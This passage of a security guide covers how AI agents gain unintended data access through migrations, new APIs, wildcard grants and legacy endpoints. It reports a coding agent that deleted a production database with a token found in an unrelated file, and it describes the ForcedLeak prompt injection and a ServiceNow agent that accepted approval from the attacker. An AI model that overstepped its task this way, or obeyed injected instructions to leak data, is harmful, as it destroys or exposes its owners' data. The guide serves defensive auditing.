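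Some of these accounts can't be removed because they do ongoing work. Azure AI Search, Microsoft's service for building search indexes, uses an account to read files and permissions from SharePoint. According to Microsoft's documentation, that account can have full control of every SharePoint site in the company or only of sites an administrator selects. The narrower option takes more work because someone has to grant access site by site, but it limits what an agent could reach with the account's credential.

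### Search indexes that keep old permissions

Many agents answer questions from a search index instead of opening the original files. The index holds the text of each document and, if the team has set this up, a list of the users and groups who may read it. When someone sends a query, the service checks that person's identity and groups against the stored lists and leaves out any documents they may not read. If the permissions on an original file change, search results won't reflect the change until the stored list is updated.

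In preview versions of Azure AI Search before May 2026, the indexer recorded a SharePoint file's permissions when it first read the file. Later changes had no effect unless somebody asked for the file to be indexed again. The version released that month picks up permission changes on files that have their own permissions. It still misses changes to permissions that files inherit from a site, library or folder, unless an administrator runs the `/resync` command and the indexer then runs again. Microsoft warns that the index otherwise "serves stale ACL data", meaning outdated access control lists.

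After a migration, an agent may still be able to quote files that an administrator has since restricted. Suppose the indexer runs on Monday and records that all staff can read a newly migrated library. On Tuesday an administrator notices the mistake and closes the library to everyone outside human resources. The change takes effect in SharePoint immediately. The indexer runs again on Wednesday, but it doesn't update the files' entries in the index because the files inherit their permissions from the library. On Thursday an agent working for the receptionist can still quote from them.

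Indexing services differ in which access data can go out of date. According to Microsoft's guide to query-time access control, Azure looks up a person's Microsoft Entra groups when the query arrives, so removing someone from a group can take effect without another indexing run. Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, works out group membership from data it collected from SharePoint earlier, so both the document's permissions and the person's groups may be out of date. Teams that load permissions into Azure's index themselves, rather than through an indexer, must also update them whenever the source changes.

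Microsoft engineers advised teams in April 2026 to run indexing on a schedule, start a new run when SharePoint permissions change, and refresh sensitive material more often. A team that needs SharePoint's full rules can choose a version of the service that queries SharePoint directly, which leaves permissions under SharePoint's control.

An index can also expose restricted documents when its permission lists are up to date. Azure supports up to 1,000 permission entries on a SharePoint file and may not enforce any beyond that limit. Two preview versions from 2025 returned every document when a program called the index with a service key and no user identity. An agent using its own key could have made such a call. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and these calls no longer return restricted documents. Administrators can still request unfiltered results to investigate a fault, using a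 permission included in the "Search Index Data Contributor" role, so agents that answer users' questions should not have that role.

A team can test for most of these problems by putting a document containing a made-up phrase in a migrated folder, letting the indexer run, and then removing a test account's access at the library level. After the next scheduled run, the team can search for the phrase as that account. If the document appears, every permission change at that level needs a manual refresh, including any made on the last day of the migration. The team should also delete the index built on the old system, which otherwise remains searchable with the old permissions.

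### Copilot and the GitHub repositories

The security firm Lasso documented a similar problem on the public internet. Somebody had briefly made one of the company's own GitHub code repositories public by mistake. After Lasso made it private again, the repository's GitHub page returned an error, but Microsoft's Copilot assistant still returned content from it. Copilot appeared to be using a copy that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had saved while the repository was public.

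Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes how the company's researchers estimated the scale of the problem. They used a log of public GitHub activity to list organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, then tried to open each one. Where GitHub returned an error, meaning that the owner had deleted the repository or made it private, they searched Bing for saved pages and scanned those for passwords and keys.

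They recovered material from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft itself. The material contained more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets. They also found more than 100 internal software packages that attackers might imitate by publishing malicious packages under the same names.

Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024, according to Lasso's press release. Microsoft classed it as low severity and called the caching acceptable, but removed the links to saved pages from Bing and closed the web address that served them. This change came in January 2025 according to the press release, but within two weeks according to the researchers' post. On 14 January, after the fix, the researchers asked Copilot about another repository that had been removed from GitHub, and it returned code from it, which showed that the assistant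 could still use saved pages that people could no longer open.

The researchers retrieved 20,580 repositories from Bing's cache, but they showed Copilot returning content only in individual examples, so the study does not establish that it would have produced material from all of them. Their report describes no attacker using the method. Lasso sells products that protect AI systems and would gain from customers' alarm. Even so, simple tests support the finding that matters for a migration. Restricting access to the original left a derived copy available to an assistant, and blocking people from that copy did not block the assistant.

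The owner of an exposed source should replace any password or key it contained before making it private, because nobody can be sure who has a copy. Asking the assistant afterwards for a distinctive phrase from the source can show that a copy remains, but failing to get the phrase does not prove that every copy is gone.

The Lasso case involved a change of visibility, not a move to a new platform. For migrations, the evidence above comes from vendors' explanations of how their tools behave. None of these names a customer whose migration exposed documents to Copilot or to Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, and they give no basis for estimating how often this happens. Complaints to vendors may also be a misleading guide to how often it happens. Atlassian's *Important migration tasks*, a troubleshooting list, notes that permissions "don't always migrate as expected", and the symptom it gives is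 that users cannot see all of their content.

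## New APIs that give existing credentials more power

An agent can gain access to data even if the data doesn't move. When a company turns on a new API, credentials it issued years earlier for another purpose may work there too.

### Published keys that began to open Gemini

Google Cloud customers divide their work into projects, each with its own services, bills and permissions. A program can identify its project by sending an API key, a string that begins with "AIza". For years Google told developers that they could publish these keys. It instructed Google Maps developers to paste the key into the code of a web page, where any visitor can read it, and wrote in the security checklist for Firebase, its toolkit for building apps, that API keys are not secrets. This advice was sound while a key did little more than identify the project to bill.

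Google later let the same keys access its Gemini API, which can store documents that customers upload and text that they cache for repeated use. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, published by the firm Truffle Security in February 2026, Joe Leon reported that once somebody turned on the Gemini API in a project, every unrestricted key in that project could access it, including keys on public web pages. Key owners received no warning or email. New keys were unrestricted by default.

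A developer could cause this without thinking about the company's website. Google AI Studio, where developers create Gemini keys, lets them import an existing project. Google says that creating a key there requires permission to enable services, because the Gemini API has to be on. Making one key for a prototype could therefore change what the Maps key on the company's home page can access.

An outsider could copy the key from the page and list the stored files with one request. The same key let them read uploaded documents and cached text, run up charges, or use up the project's quota so that the owner's Gemini service stopped working.

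Leon's team searched the November 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive holding about 700 tebibytes of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that Gemini accepted. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies, recruitment firms and Google. One of Google's keys had been on the public website of a Google product since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

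The researchers tested that key by asking Gemini for its list of available models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes in a summary of the research that they checked all 2,863 keys this way. A successful reply proves that Gemini accepts the key, but the project behind it may hold no files. The number of projects with documents an outsider could have read is unknown and may be much smaller than 2,863.

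Google at first saw no fault in this.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Truffle Security reports the problem to Google |
| 25 November | Google replies that the behaviour is intended |
| 1–2 December | Truffle Security supplies examples from Google's own websites; Google reclassifies the report as a bug and asks for the full list of keys |
| 12 December | Google shares a plan for fixing the problem and begins to block the exposed keys from Gemini |
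| 13 January 2026 | Google classifies it as "Single-Service Privilege Escalation, READ" |
| Late February | Truffle Security publishes its findings after the 90-day disclosure period ends |
| 7 May | Gemini starts blocking unrestricted keys that have been dormant for a long time |
| 19 June | Gemini starts rejecting all unrestricted keys |
| September | Google's planned date for rejecting every key of the old type |

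It is less clear whether anyone exploited the flaw before Google acted, and The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reported in February that this was not known. The article mentions a Reddit user who usually spent $180 a month and blamed a stolen key for $82,314 of charges in two days. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds a Canadian small business with a $10,000 bill and a developer who spoke of $1 million. These are the owners' own accounts of financial losses, not stolen documents, and some of the keys may have been ordinary Gemini keys that leaked another way.

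Outsiders gained access here to material stored with an AI service, and no agent's own access grew. But a company that builds an agent on Gemini may upload the agent's working documents to that same store, where someone with a forgotten Maps key could open them. An agent can also hold one of these keys itself, for example to use a mapping tool, and would then have gained access to files stored with Gemini when somebody enabled the API. Its baseline would have listed the key correctly but not the key's new access to those files.

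### What Google's fix leaves to the customer

Google is replacing the old "standard" key with an authorization key, or auth key. Each auth key belongs to a service account, so Google can identify the caller and apply that account's permissions. By default, it gives access only to the Gemini API. A Google notice confirms that the company began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June. It is less certain whether the September step has taken effect, because Google's instructions still described it as upcoming early that month. An owner can check whether an old key still works by sending one request with it.

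Since June, a standard key has needed an explicit list of the APIs it may call. A key that lists both Gemini and Maps still works, and a copy on a public web page can still be used to call Gemini. Such keys can be found in the Google Cloud console but not in AI Studio, which shows at most 100 keys and only those that are unrestricted or limited to Gemini.

According to Google, requests made with auth keys do not appear in the service account's usage metrics. An agent could call Gemini all day while its account looks idle, and an administrator might delete the account as unused.

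Google has also been tightening a related route, in which phone apps and web pages call Gemini directly through Firebase. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) describes a rule requiring these calls to carry proof that they come from the genuine app. Google set the rule to start on 2 November 2026, but developers with older apps in use can postpone it until 21 January 2027.

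### MCP endpoints that come on with other services

In December 2025 Google Cloud began offering its own MCP servers that let an agent query a database or manage virtual machines. At first a customer had to enable each server separately. An administrator could also control use of the servers across an organisation with the `gcp.managed.allowedMCPServices` setting.

Both arrangements ended on 17 March 2026. Since then, according to Google Cloud's release notes, turning on a supported service also makes its MCP endpoint available, with the change reaching regions gradually. The organisation-wide setting stopped working on the same date. Google had given 28 days' notice and recommended replacing the setting with deny policies. These rules in Identity and Access Management (IAM), Google Cloud's permission system, block an action even if a role allows it.

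Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* explains that a caller needs the permission `mcp.tools.call` on the project, as well as the ordinary permissions on the data, to use one of these servers. A caller missing either gets an error. For BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, Google Cloud's *Use the BigQuery MCP server* lists three permissions: one to call the tools, one to run a query and one to read the table. Anyone can fetch the list of BigQuery tools without signing in, but it contains only the tools' names and descriptions, not customer data.

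The standard way to give an agent the first permission is to grant it the MCP Tool User role. Other roles may also include that permission, so a reviewer should search for the permission rather than the role.

The change could nevertheless widen an agent's access at a company that relied on the old setting. Suppose a retailer's stock agent has the MCP Tool User role on a project. Its account can read BigQuery tables and also the files in Cloud Storage, because a nightly script uses the same account to copy them. The agent itself can only call MCP tools, and the organisation's setting allowed MCP for BigQuery alone. Let D be what the account may do with data, M the services whose MCP tools it may call, and V the services that the old setting allowed. The agent's access through MCP was

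D ∩ M ∩ V

before the change and D ∩ M after it. The agent can now read the stored files, although its roles are exactly the same as before. In the terms used for the dental practice, a restriction was lost.

The retailer can restore the limit with a deny policy that has this condition:

```
!(resource.service == 'bigquery.googleapis.com')
|| api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
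```

The first line blocks the tools of every service except BigQuery. The second blocks any tool that Google has not marked as read-only, which for BigQuery means `execute_sql`. Unmarked tools are treated as able to make changes, so the agent can't use any that Google adds later.

Deny policies of this kind have gaps that the retailer should know about:

- They govern calls to MCP tools and nothing else. If the agent can run its own code, it can still call the ordinary Cloud Storage API with the same account.
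- The MCP conditions do not work on the server for Resource Manager, the service that organises a customer's projects.
- Google Cloud's *Access control with Identity and Access Management* notes that IAM cannot control MCP servers that other companies run.
- Administrators have to manage conditions on a service or tool name from the command line, because the web console does not offer them.

The cleanest fix is to remove the storage permission and give the nightly script its own account. Google likewise recommends a separate identity for agents that use MCP tools. An administrator can check whether an agent has already used the new route by searching BigQuery's past queries for the tag `goog-mcp-server:true`, which marks those that came through the MCP server.

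### Grants written as patterns

An unrestricted Google key opened Gemini because "unrestricted" is a rule with no list behind it. It covers any API in the project, including one that somebody turns on years later. Many grants in cloud systems are patterns of this kind, like the dental practice's grant for everything in its shared folder. If N(t) is everything that exists at time t, a grant with the pattern p covers

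{ x ∈ N(t) : x matches p }

This set grows whenever something new matches.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, grants permissions in rules such as this:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: ["*"]
  resources: ["*"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

The asterisks stand for every type of object in every group of APIs. A company might give this role to an agent that diagnoses faults because the role is read-only, but it lets the agent read everything in the system, including the objects where Kubernetes stores passwords. If a team later installs a backup program that adds its own types of object, the agent can read those too. Naming the groups and types in the role prevents this. Roles without asterisks can also gain permissions. Kubernetes's built-in "view" role automatically includes the rules of any other role that has a certain label, so whoever installs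 an add-on can extend "view" for everyone who has it.

Policies in Amazon's cloud can use patterns to specify both actions and resources. An agent's policy might allow `s3:Get*`, meaning every action in the storage service whose name begins with "Get", on every storage area whose name begins with `reports-`. The agent's access widens if Amazon adds a matching action or a colleague creates a storage area called `reports-payroll`.

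Cloud vendors also publish and update ready-made roles. Amazon's ReadOnlyAccess policy, for instance, covers many services, and Amazon edits it as those services change. Each edit applies to every account that holds the policy, without going through the customer's own change process, because the customer hasn't changed anything. A company can write its own fixed policy instead, but it will then have to add new actions by hand whenever the agent needs them, which is more work and sometimes stops the agent.

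Whether a pattern is dangerous depends on which side of the rule it stands. Here is what happens when Google adds a new tool to one of its MCP servers, under four ways of writing the rule:

| The rule | The agent and the new tool |
|---|---|
| Allow every tool of this service | Can call it |
| Allow only the tools named here | Cannot call it |
| Allow every tool, but deny the tools named here | Can call it |
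| Allow every tool, but deny all except the tools named here | Cannot call it |

The general advice is to allow specific items by name and to deny them by pattern. Google Cloud customers could not apply this to individual MCP tools until 2 July 2026, when IAM rules could first name a single tool. If the only suitable role is broad, Google recommends adding a condition to narrow it, according to IT Brief UK.

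If a grant contains an asterisk, the word "all" or the name of a vendor's role, the baseline should store both its text and the full list of what it covered on that date. The text alone won't show what has been added since.

### From Exchange Web Services to Microsoft Graph

A new API that replaces an old one is harder to judge, because their permissions seldom match. Programs have long used the Exchange Web Services (EWS) API to read mail, calendars and contacts in Microsoft's Exchange Online. Microsoft is retiring EWS in favour of Microsoft Graph, a newer API for all of Microsoft 365, so agents that use EWS will need new permissions.

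Graph permissions can be narrower than EWS permissions in the kinds of data they cover. Microsoft describes EWS access as all or nothing, since a program that can open a mailbox can reach everything in it. Under Graph, an administrator can let a program read calendars but not mail. However, when an administrator consents to an application permission in Graph, which a program uses under its own identity, the consent covers every mailbox in the organisation by default. In 2022 Microsoft called such permissions "coarse-grained" and said that they lead to over-privileged applications.

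A company might have 900 mailboxes and a scheduling agent that serves the 40 people in its Toronto office. Suppose an administrator had limited the agent's EWS access to those 40 mailboxes. The agent's access after the move depends on how the administrator sets up Graph.

| Arrangement | Kind of data | Mailboxes |
|---|---|---|
| EWS, limited to Toronto | Everything in the mailbox | 40 |
| Graph, with consent to read calendars and no further limit | Calendars | 900 |
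| Graph, with a role limited to Toronto, but the general consent still in place | Calendars | 900 |
| Graph, with a role limited to Toronto and the general consent removed | Calendars | 40 |

The arrangement most likely to mislead is the one where the administrator has set up the limited role correctly and forgotten the consent. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains why the limit has no effect. An administrator can grant access in two places, in Entra ID, where the grant covers the whole organisation, and in Exchange, where it can cover a chosen set of mailboxes. The two grants add up. If T is the set of all mailboxes and R the set that the limited role covers, the agent can reach

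T ∪ R = T

Microsoft's FAQ includes an administrator's complaint that an application can still open mailboxes outside its scope, so people evidently leave the old consent in place. The FAQ has no figures on how often this happens.

Some companies already limit their Entra grants with an older tool, the Application Access Policy. It restricts the Entra grant to a set of mailboxes, A, but doesn't affect roles granted in Exchange, so a program can reach every mailbox in A ∪ R, where R is the set those roles cover. In an extreme example from Microsoft, the policy limits the Entra grant to one mailbox and a role covers all the others, so the program can open every mailbox.

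Microsoft's instructions for replacing such a policy are to define the new scope, register the program in Exchange, assign the limited role, remove the consent in Entra, and only then remove the old policy. If the administrator removes the policy before the consent, nothing limits the consent, and the agent can reach all 900 mailboxes until somebody removes it.

Microsoft's `Test-ServicePrincipalAuthorization` command reports whether a program's role covers a given mailbox, but it leaves out permissions granted in Entra. For the scheduling agent with the forgotten consent, it would report a Vancouver office mailbox as out of scope even though the agent could still read that calendar. The administrator has to check the Entra permissions separately and then have the agent request a Vancouver calendar. Permission changes can take between 30 minutes and two hours to apply, so the result of a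 request sent right after a change may not reflect it.

An administrator who rebuilds the limits from the old ones can miss two further details. First, if the new scope uses an existing group, it covers only the group's direct members. If the Toronto group contains a smaller group for the sales team, the agent loses access to the sales team's calendars, and somebody in a hurry might restore it by consenting for the whole organisation. Second, exclusive scopes, which companies use to keep most administrators away from sensitive mailboxes such as the chief executive's, do not restrict applications, so an agent may have access to a mailbox that is closed to most administrators.

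None of this applies to an agent that acts with its user's rights, and moving from EWS to Graph may even narrow its access. An assistant that has only a calendar permission in Graph can't open Alice's mail, though it could through EWS.

Many companies will encounter the change when a supplier asks for new permissions. Quest has told customers that its mailbox migration software needs additional Graph permissions because of the EWS retirement, including permission to read mail in all mailboxes and to read calendars. These may add little to what the software could already do through EWS, but the request gives the administrator a reason to ask which mailboxes the supplier needs, and to remove the EWS permission once the new ones work. Until the administrator removes it, the software has both kinds of access.

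The overlap will last for months. Microsoft's *Exchange Web Services (EWS) retirement update* (2026), published in February, schedules the phase-out from 1 October 2026 to 1 April 2027. A September notice, *Review and configure EWSAllowedAppIDs before Exchange Web Services access changes* (2026), schedules the rollout of new access rules from early October 2026 to late June 2027. Under those rules, only applications on an organisation's allow list can keep using EWS. If EWS is switched on and the customer has no list, Microsoft creates one from the previous 60 days of use.

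Microsoft warns that its lists may omit programs that run rarely and include programs that no longer need EWS. Because the lists are based on past use rather than approval, a forgotten trial agent that made one call in August could be included. Administrators can keep control of the list by writing it before the change arrives, because Microsoft does not alter existing lists.

### Tools that appear after approval

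An agent's approved list of tools goes out of date when the provider of an MCP server adds tools to the server. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* warns that the agent's behaviour "can change significantly" as a result.

A new tool gives an agent new access only if the agent's credential allows what the tool does. Limiting an agent's tools is therefore weak protection when its credential is broad. If a support agent's account can delete records but none of its tools can, the only safeguard is the missing tool, which someone else could add in a product update.

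A tool can also change while its name stays the same. A provider can rewrite the tool's description, which the model reads when choosing what to call, or add a parameter that lets a search tool cover all folders instead of one. Comparing names would miss both changes. The following Python code keeps a fingerprint of each tool's whole definition and reports any difference. It assumes a function, `list_tools`, that fetches the current list from the server.

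```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

approved = json.load(open("approved_tools.json"))   # name -> fingerprint
current = {t["name"]: fingerprint(t) for t in list_tools()}

for name in current:
    if name not in approved:
        print("New tool:", name)
    elif current[name] != approved[name]:
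        print("Changed definition:", name)
```

BigQuery's server provides its tool list without a sign-in, so a company can run this check on it every night from a machine that holds no credential. But if the provider changes how a tool works and not its definition, the fingerprint stays the same, and only a test request would show the difference.

A company can go further and pin a version, which means keeping the approved version until someone approves another. Whether it can do this fully depends on where the server runs. A local MCP server runs on the company's own machine, so the company can install a particular release and keep it. A remote server runs on the provider's machines, and the provider decides when to change it. When Google's servers began supporting a new version of the MCP standard in September 2026, customers did not have to install anything. The change was backward compatible,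 but customers had no old release to stay on. With a remote server, a company can pin only its own side, by having the agent's software offer the model only the approved tools, with their approved definitions.

A pinned release keeps its security flaws, and in 2026, with the number of newly recorded flaws running at more than twice the previous year's total, a server that nobody has updated for a year is a risk. Accepting every update automatically brings fixes quickly, but it also brings any tools the provider has added. The six national agencies favour approved lists of tools and versions. Their advice seems right for an agent that can change data or read sensitive records, provided that somebody is responsible for reviewing new releases. For most teams, it is reasonable to review releases monthly and handle security fixes at once. An agent that can only read public price lists can take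 updates as they come, because its credential already limits the harm a new tool can do.

### Checks before enabling an API

The order below puts the cheap checks first, and each later step relies on the lists made in the ones before it.

1. Ask whether the API can go into a new project. A Gemini prototype in a project of its own would have left the company's Maps key harmless. Few people should hold the permission to enable APIs in projects that contain real data, since one click there affects every credential in the project.

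2. Find out what else comes on with it. The provider's release notes are the place to look, including notes from the past few months. Google Cloud's change to MCP endpoints appeared there four weeks before it took effect, and an administrator who enabled BigQuery in April without reading them would have had no reason to expect an MCP server.

3. List every credential in the project and what each may call. Leon advises starting with the oldest keys, because developers are most likely to have published those when Google still described keys as safe to share. Limit each key to the APIs it needs. If a published key can already open something sensitive, make a new key, move the application to it and delete the old one.

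4. Work out which agents would gain access. Go through the pattern grants in the baseline and see which of them match the new API's actions. For each agent on the resulting list, the sponsor decides whether it should have the access. Where nobody can say why an agent needs it, the answer is no.

5. Put the limits in place. Write the deny rules, conditions and mailbox scopes before anyone enables the API, so that there is no afternoon on which the API is open and the rules are still a draft. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announces that allow and deny policies now work on agents' own identities, which makes it possible to block one agent without blocking the staff who share its project.

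6. If the API replaces an older one, write down who will remove the old permission, and when. The plan should give the order of the steps, as in the Exchange example, where removing the policy too early opens every mailbox.

7. Rehearse in a test project that holds invented data. Give a test agent the same roles as the real one, enable the API, and send two requests under the agent's identity, one that should succeed and one that should fail. If the forbidden request succeeds, go back to the list of grants. If both behave as expected, save the results, the date and the server's list of tools with the baseline, and enable the API in the real project.

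## Old interfaces that stay open after their replacement

When a company releases a new API or endpoint, it usually keeps the old one running because customers' programs depend on it. The old one, called a legacy interface, gives an agent another route to the same data. Companies often add safeguards only to the new interface, so an agent may do far more damage through the old one, even with identical permissions on both.

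### Why safeguards end up on one route

Compatibility is one reason vendors leave old APIs unchanged. Suppose a customer's script deletes a test database every night and creates a new one with the same name. If the vendor adds a two-day undo period to the old API, the name may stay in use and the script will fail. The vendor can't see all its customers' scripts, so it leaves the old behaviour alone, though it can change its own web pages at any time.

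Designers also tend to add safeguards with people in mind. A web page can ask the user to type a database's name before deleting it, but an API, where a program sends a request and gets an answer, has no obvious place for that step.

A person using the vendor's web dashboard always sees the current version with its warnings. A coding agent that can run commands writes its own requests, which it may base on documentation, a sample in the company's code or examples from its training data, any of which can be years old. If the old endpoint accepts the credential, the request succeeds, and the reply doesn't show that the dashboard would have asked for confirmation.

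Some safeguards limit the damage from an action without blocking it, so they don't appear in the formula for effective access. An undo period is an example. Number the open routes 1 to n again, and let w be the time the owner has to reverse a deletion made by each route. The undo period that the data really has is

min(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

A 48-hour undo period on one route does not protect data that another route can delete immediately. Customers of Railway, a cloud hosting company, were in this position until late April 2026.

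### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.

The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent decided to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database's files. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then used the token to send a single request to Railway's API. In nine seconds, the request deleted the production volume, which held the live data of PocketOS's customers.

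This happened in real use, and the agent itself sent the request. No outsider took part, and the harm was data loss, not disclosure. Crane also published the agent's reply when he asked for an explanation. According to the reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The model produced this reply afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the request. The command, which both Crane and Railway reproduced, is much better evidence.

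If someone had deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to restore it. Railway announced this grace period in *Changelog #0252* (August 2025), which didn't mention the API. The API's `volumeDelete` operation still deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the deletion was permanent, but a developer would have had to read both pages to notice the difference.

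Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost production data in the same way. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's help forum, describes how the customer tried to remove one of two conflicting volumes with `volumeDelete` and picked the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions in the dashboard, and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The post mentions no agent, so the gap affected people too. Railway's staff knew of the difference by then, but did not change the API until the PocketOS case drew public attention.

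### Where the founder and Railway differ

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the sequence of events but disagrees about the token and the backups.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. He says that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token in effect has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to a single workspace, or to a single environment of a single project. Crane's token was the broadest kind, which covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed.

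Railway's *Public API*, the company's current documentation, suggests that each man is partly right. Customers can limit a token to one environment, so a token for staging could not have touched production. But the documentation describes no way to limit an ordinary token to certain operations. Only OAuth tokens, which outside applications use to act for a user, carry permissions the user picks. If the domains belonged to the production environment, even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete the production database.

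Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, wrote that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data, so one call destroyed both. He said his newest recoverable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the backups looked unavailable because the deletion had cascaded through the records.

The recovery of the data supports Railway's claim that other copies existed. Crane announced on 27 April that the company had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). But a backup that the customer can't see is of little use during an emergency. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer on whether recovery was possible. He had restored the three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild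 bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars.

The agent's request went to Railway's public API, which the company still presents as current and as the one behind its own dashboard. Abdelwahab calls the route a "legacy endpoint", but only the operation the agent called was old. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, a Railway employee explained that dashboard deletions already had a grace period, while the operation the agent called did not. A team that searches only for outdated addresses would miss a case like this.

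### What Railway changed

By 1 May, deletions through the API also had a 48-hour grace period, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026). Railway now also delays deleting backups and has promised to make the choice of token clearer.

The fix reduces the damage but doesn't restrict access. An account-wide token can still delete a production volume with one call, but the owner now has two days to notice the deletion. That is enough time for a booking system, whose users complain within minutes, but may not be for an archive that someone opens once a quarter.

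Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. The user signs in through a browser and picks the workspaces and projects that the agent may use. Abdelwahab claims that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue" there. At best, this is true of an agent with no other way to reach Railway. Cursor could run commands on the developer's machine, so the token in the unrelated file would have worked even with the MCP server connected.

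### An older chatbot API that could start agents

The PocketOS agent used an old operation to do something its owner had not asked for. At ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to run IT support and other internal services, an older interface let outsiders control agents.

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed scripts, called topics, for tasks such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket. The Virtual Agent API lets employees reach the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams. Each connection has a record, called a provider, that sets how the outside service proves its identity and how ServiceNow matches each user to an account.

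ServiceNow later released the Now Assist AI Agents application and extended the chatbot API to let outside programs communicate with AI agents. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, found two faults in the new providers and described them in the firm's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*. ServiceNow had given the providers the same unchanging secret on every customer's system, and anyone who presented that secret could link to any account by supplying its email address, without a password or second factor.

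Costello thought these faults carried little risk by themselves. An impostor could send the IT support desk a message that seemed to come from an administrator and ask for a new account. But the replies went to an address the impostor didn't control, and the chatbot's topics could do only what their developers had scripted.

The agents removed that limit. ServiceNow's newer API for outside agents required a ServiceNow account. It passed requests into the chatbot's queue, where an internal topic started the chosen agent. The older API could reach the same topic without that sign-in. This worked even if nobody had deployed the agent to a chat channel, as long as the agent was active and the impersonated user had the necessary permissions.

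ServiceNow shipped all customers of the application an example agent that could create a record in any table. In a demonstration, Costello started without a login and used the agent to create an account with full administrator rights. The agent paused for approval before each change, but it accepted approval from the conversation that had made the request, so Costello sent that too. Crane has called for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. Costello's demonstration suggests that approval should also come through a channel the requester doesn't control.

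| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17; 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18; 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1; 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2; 4.0.4 |

These figures come from AppOmni, which reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts, but customers who run the software themselves had to install the update. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026 and puts the first affected version of the agent application slightly later than AppOmni does, at 5.0.26. It rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Two days later CISA, the US cyber security agency, added an assessment that lists no exploitation.

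AppOmni, which sells a product for protecting ServiceNow agents, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. This claim is hard to verify, but ServiceNow itself gave it the high score and had no reason to exaggerate.

ServiceNow replaced the secrets and removed the example agent. Costello warns that customers may have repeated the design in their own integrations. He advises them to require a second factor whenever an outside identity links to an account, and to switch off unused agents. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower lists agents idle for more than 90 days. When an upgrade adds agents to a platform, the person responsible should list the older interfaces that can now start one, and check that each requires at least the same proof of identity as the new interface.

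### Trusted addresses that outlive their purpose

Old entries on a list of trusted addresses can also open a route. In September 2025, Noma Security, a firm that sells protection for AI agents, published ForcedLeak, a finding about Salesforce's Agentforce agents. Salesforce makes software for managing customers and sales leads. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's website and saves what visitors type as new leads.

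In *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, Martin (2025) describes a prompt injection attack. An outsider hides instructions in the description field of the Web-to-Lead form. When an employee later asks about that lead, the agent collects data about other leads and ends its answer with an image whose web address contains that data. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the data to whoever runs the site at that address.

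Salesforce defended against the final step by listing the sites from which its pages could load images. But the list still included my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could register it. Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that researchers did so themselves. In their demonstration, an agent read lead data, which then appeared in the logs of the researchers' server.

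Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain, and from 8 September it stopped Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. A list written in a hurry can easily collect entries that nobody maintains, and an unmaintained entry caused the original problem.

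Each entry on a trusted list should therefore have an owner, a reason and, for a domain, its registration expiry date. The same applies to addresses where a login service sends tokens, email domains whose users get accounts automatically, and outside servers that a firewall lets through. A company that stops using a domain should keep paying for it until somebody has removed it from every list, because registration costs little and the domain's trusted status may be worth a lot to an attacker.

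### Retiring an interface

The steps below are for a team that runs the old interface. A vendor's customer can do most of them, but only the vendor can do the blocking and deleting for everyone.

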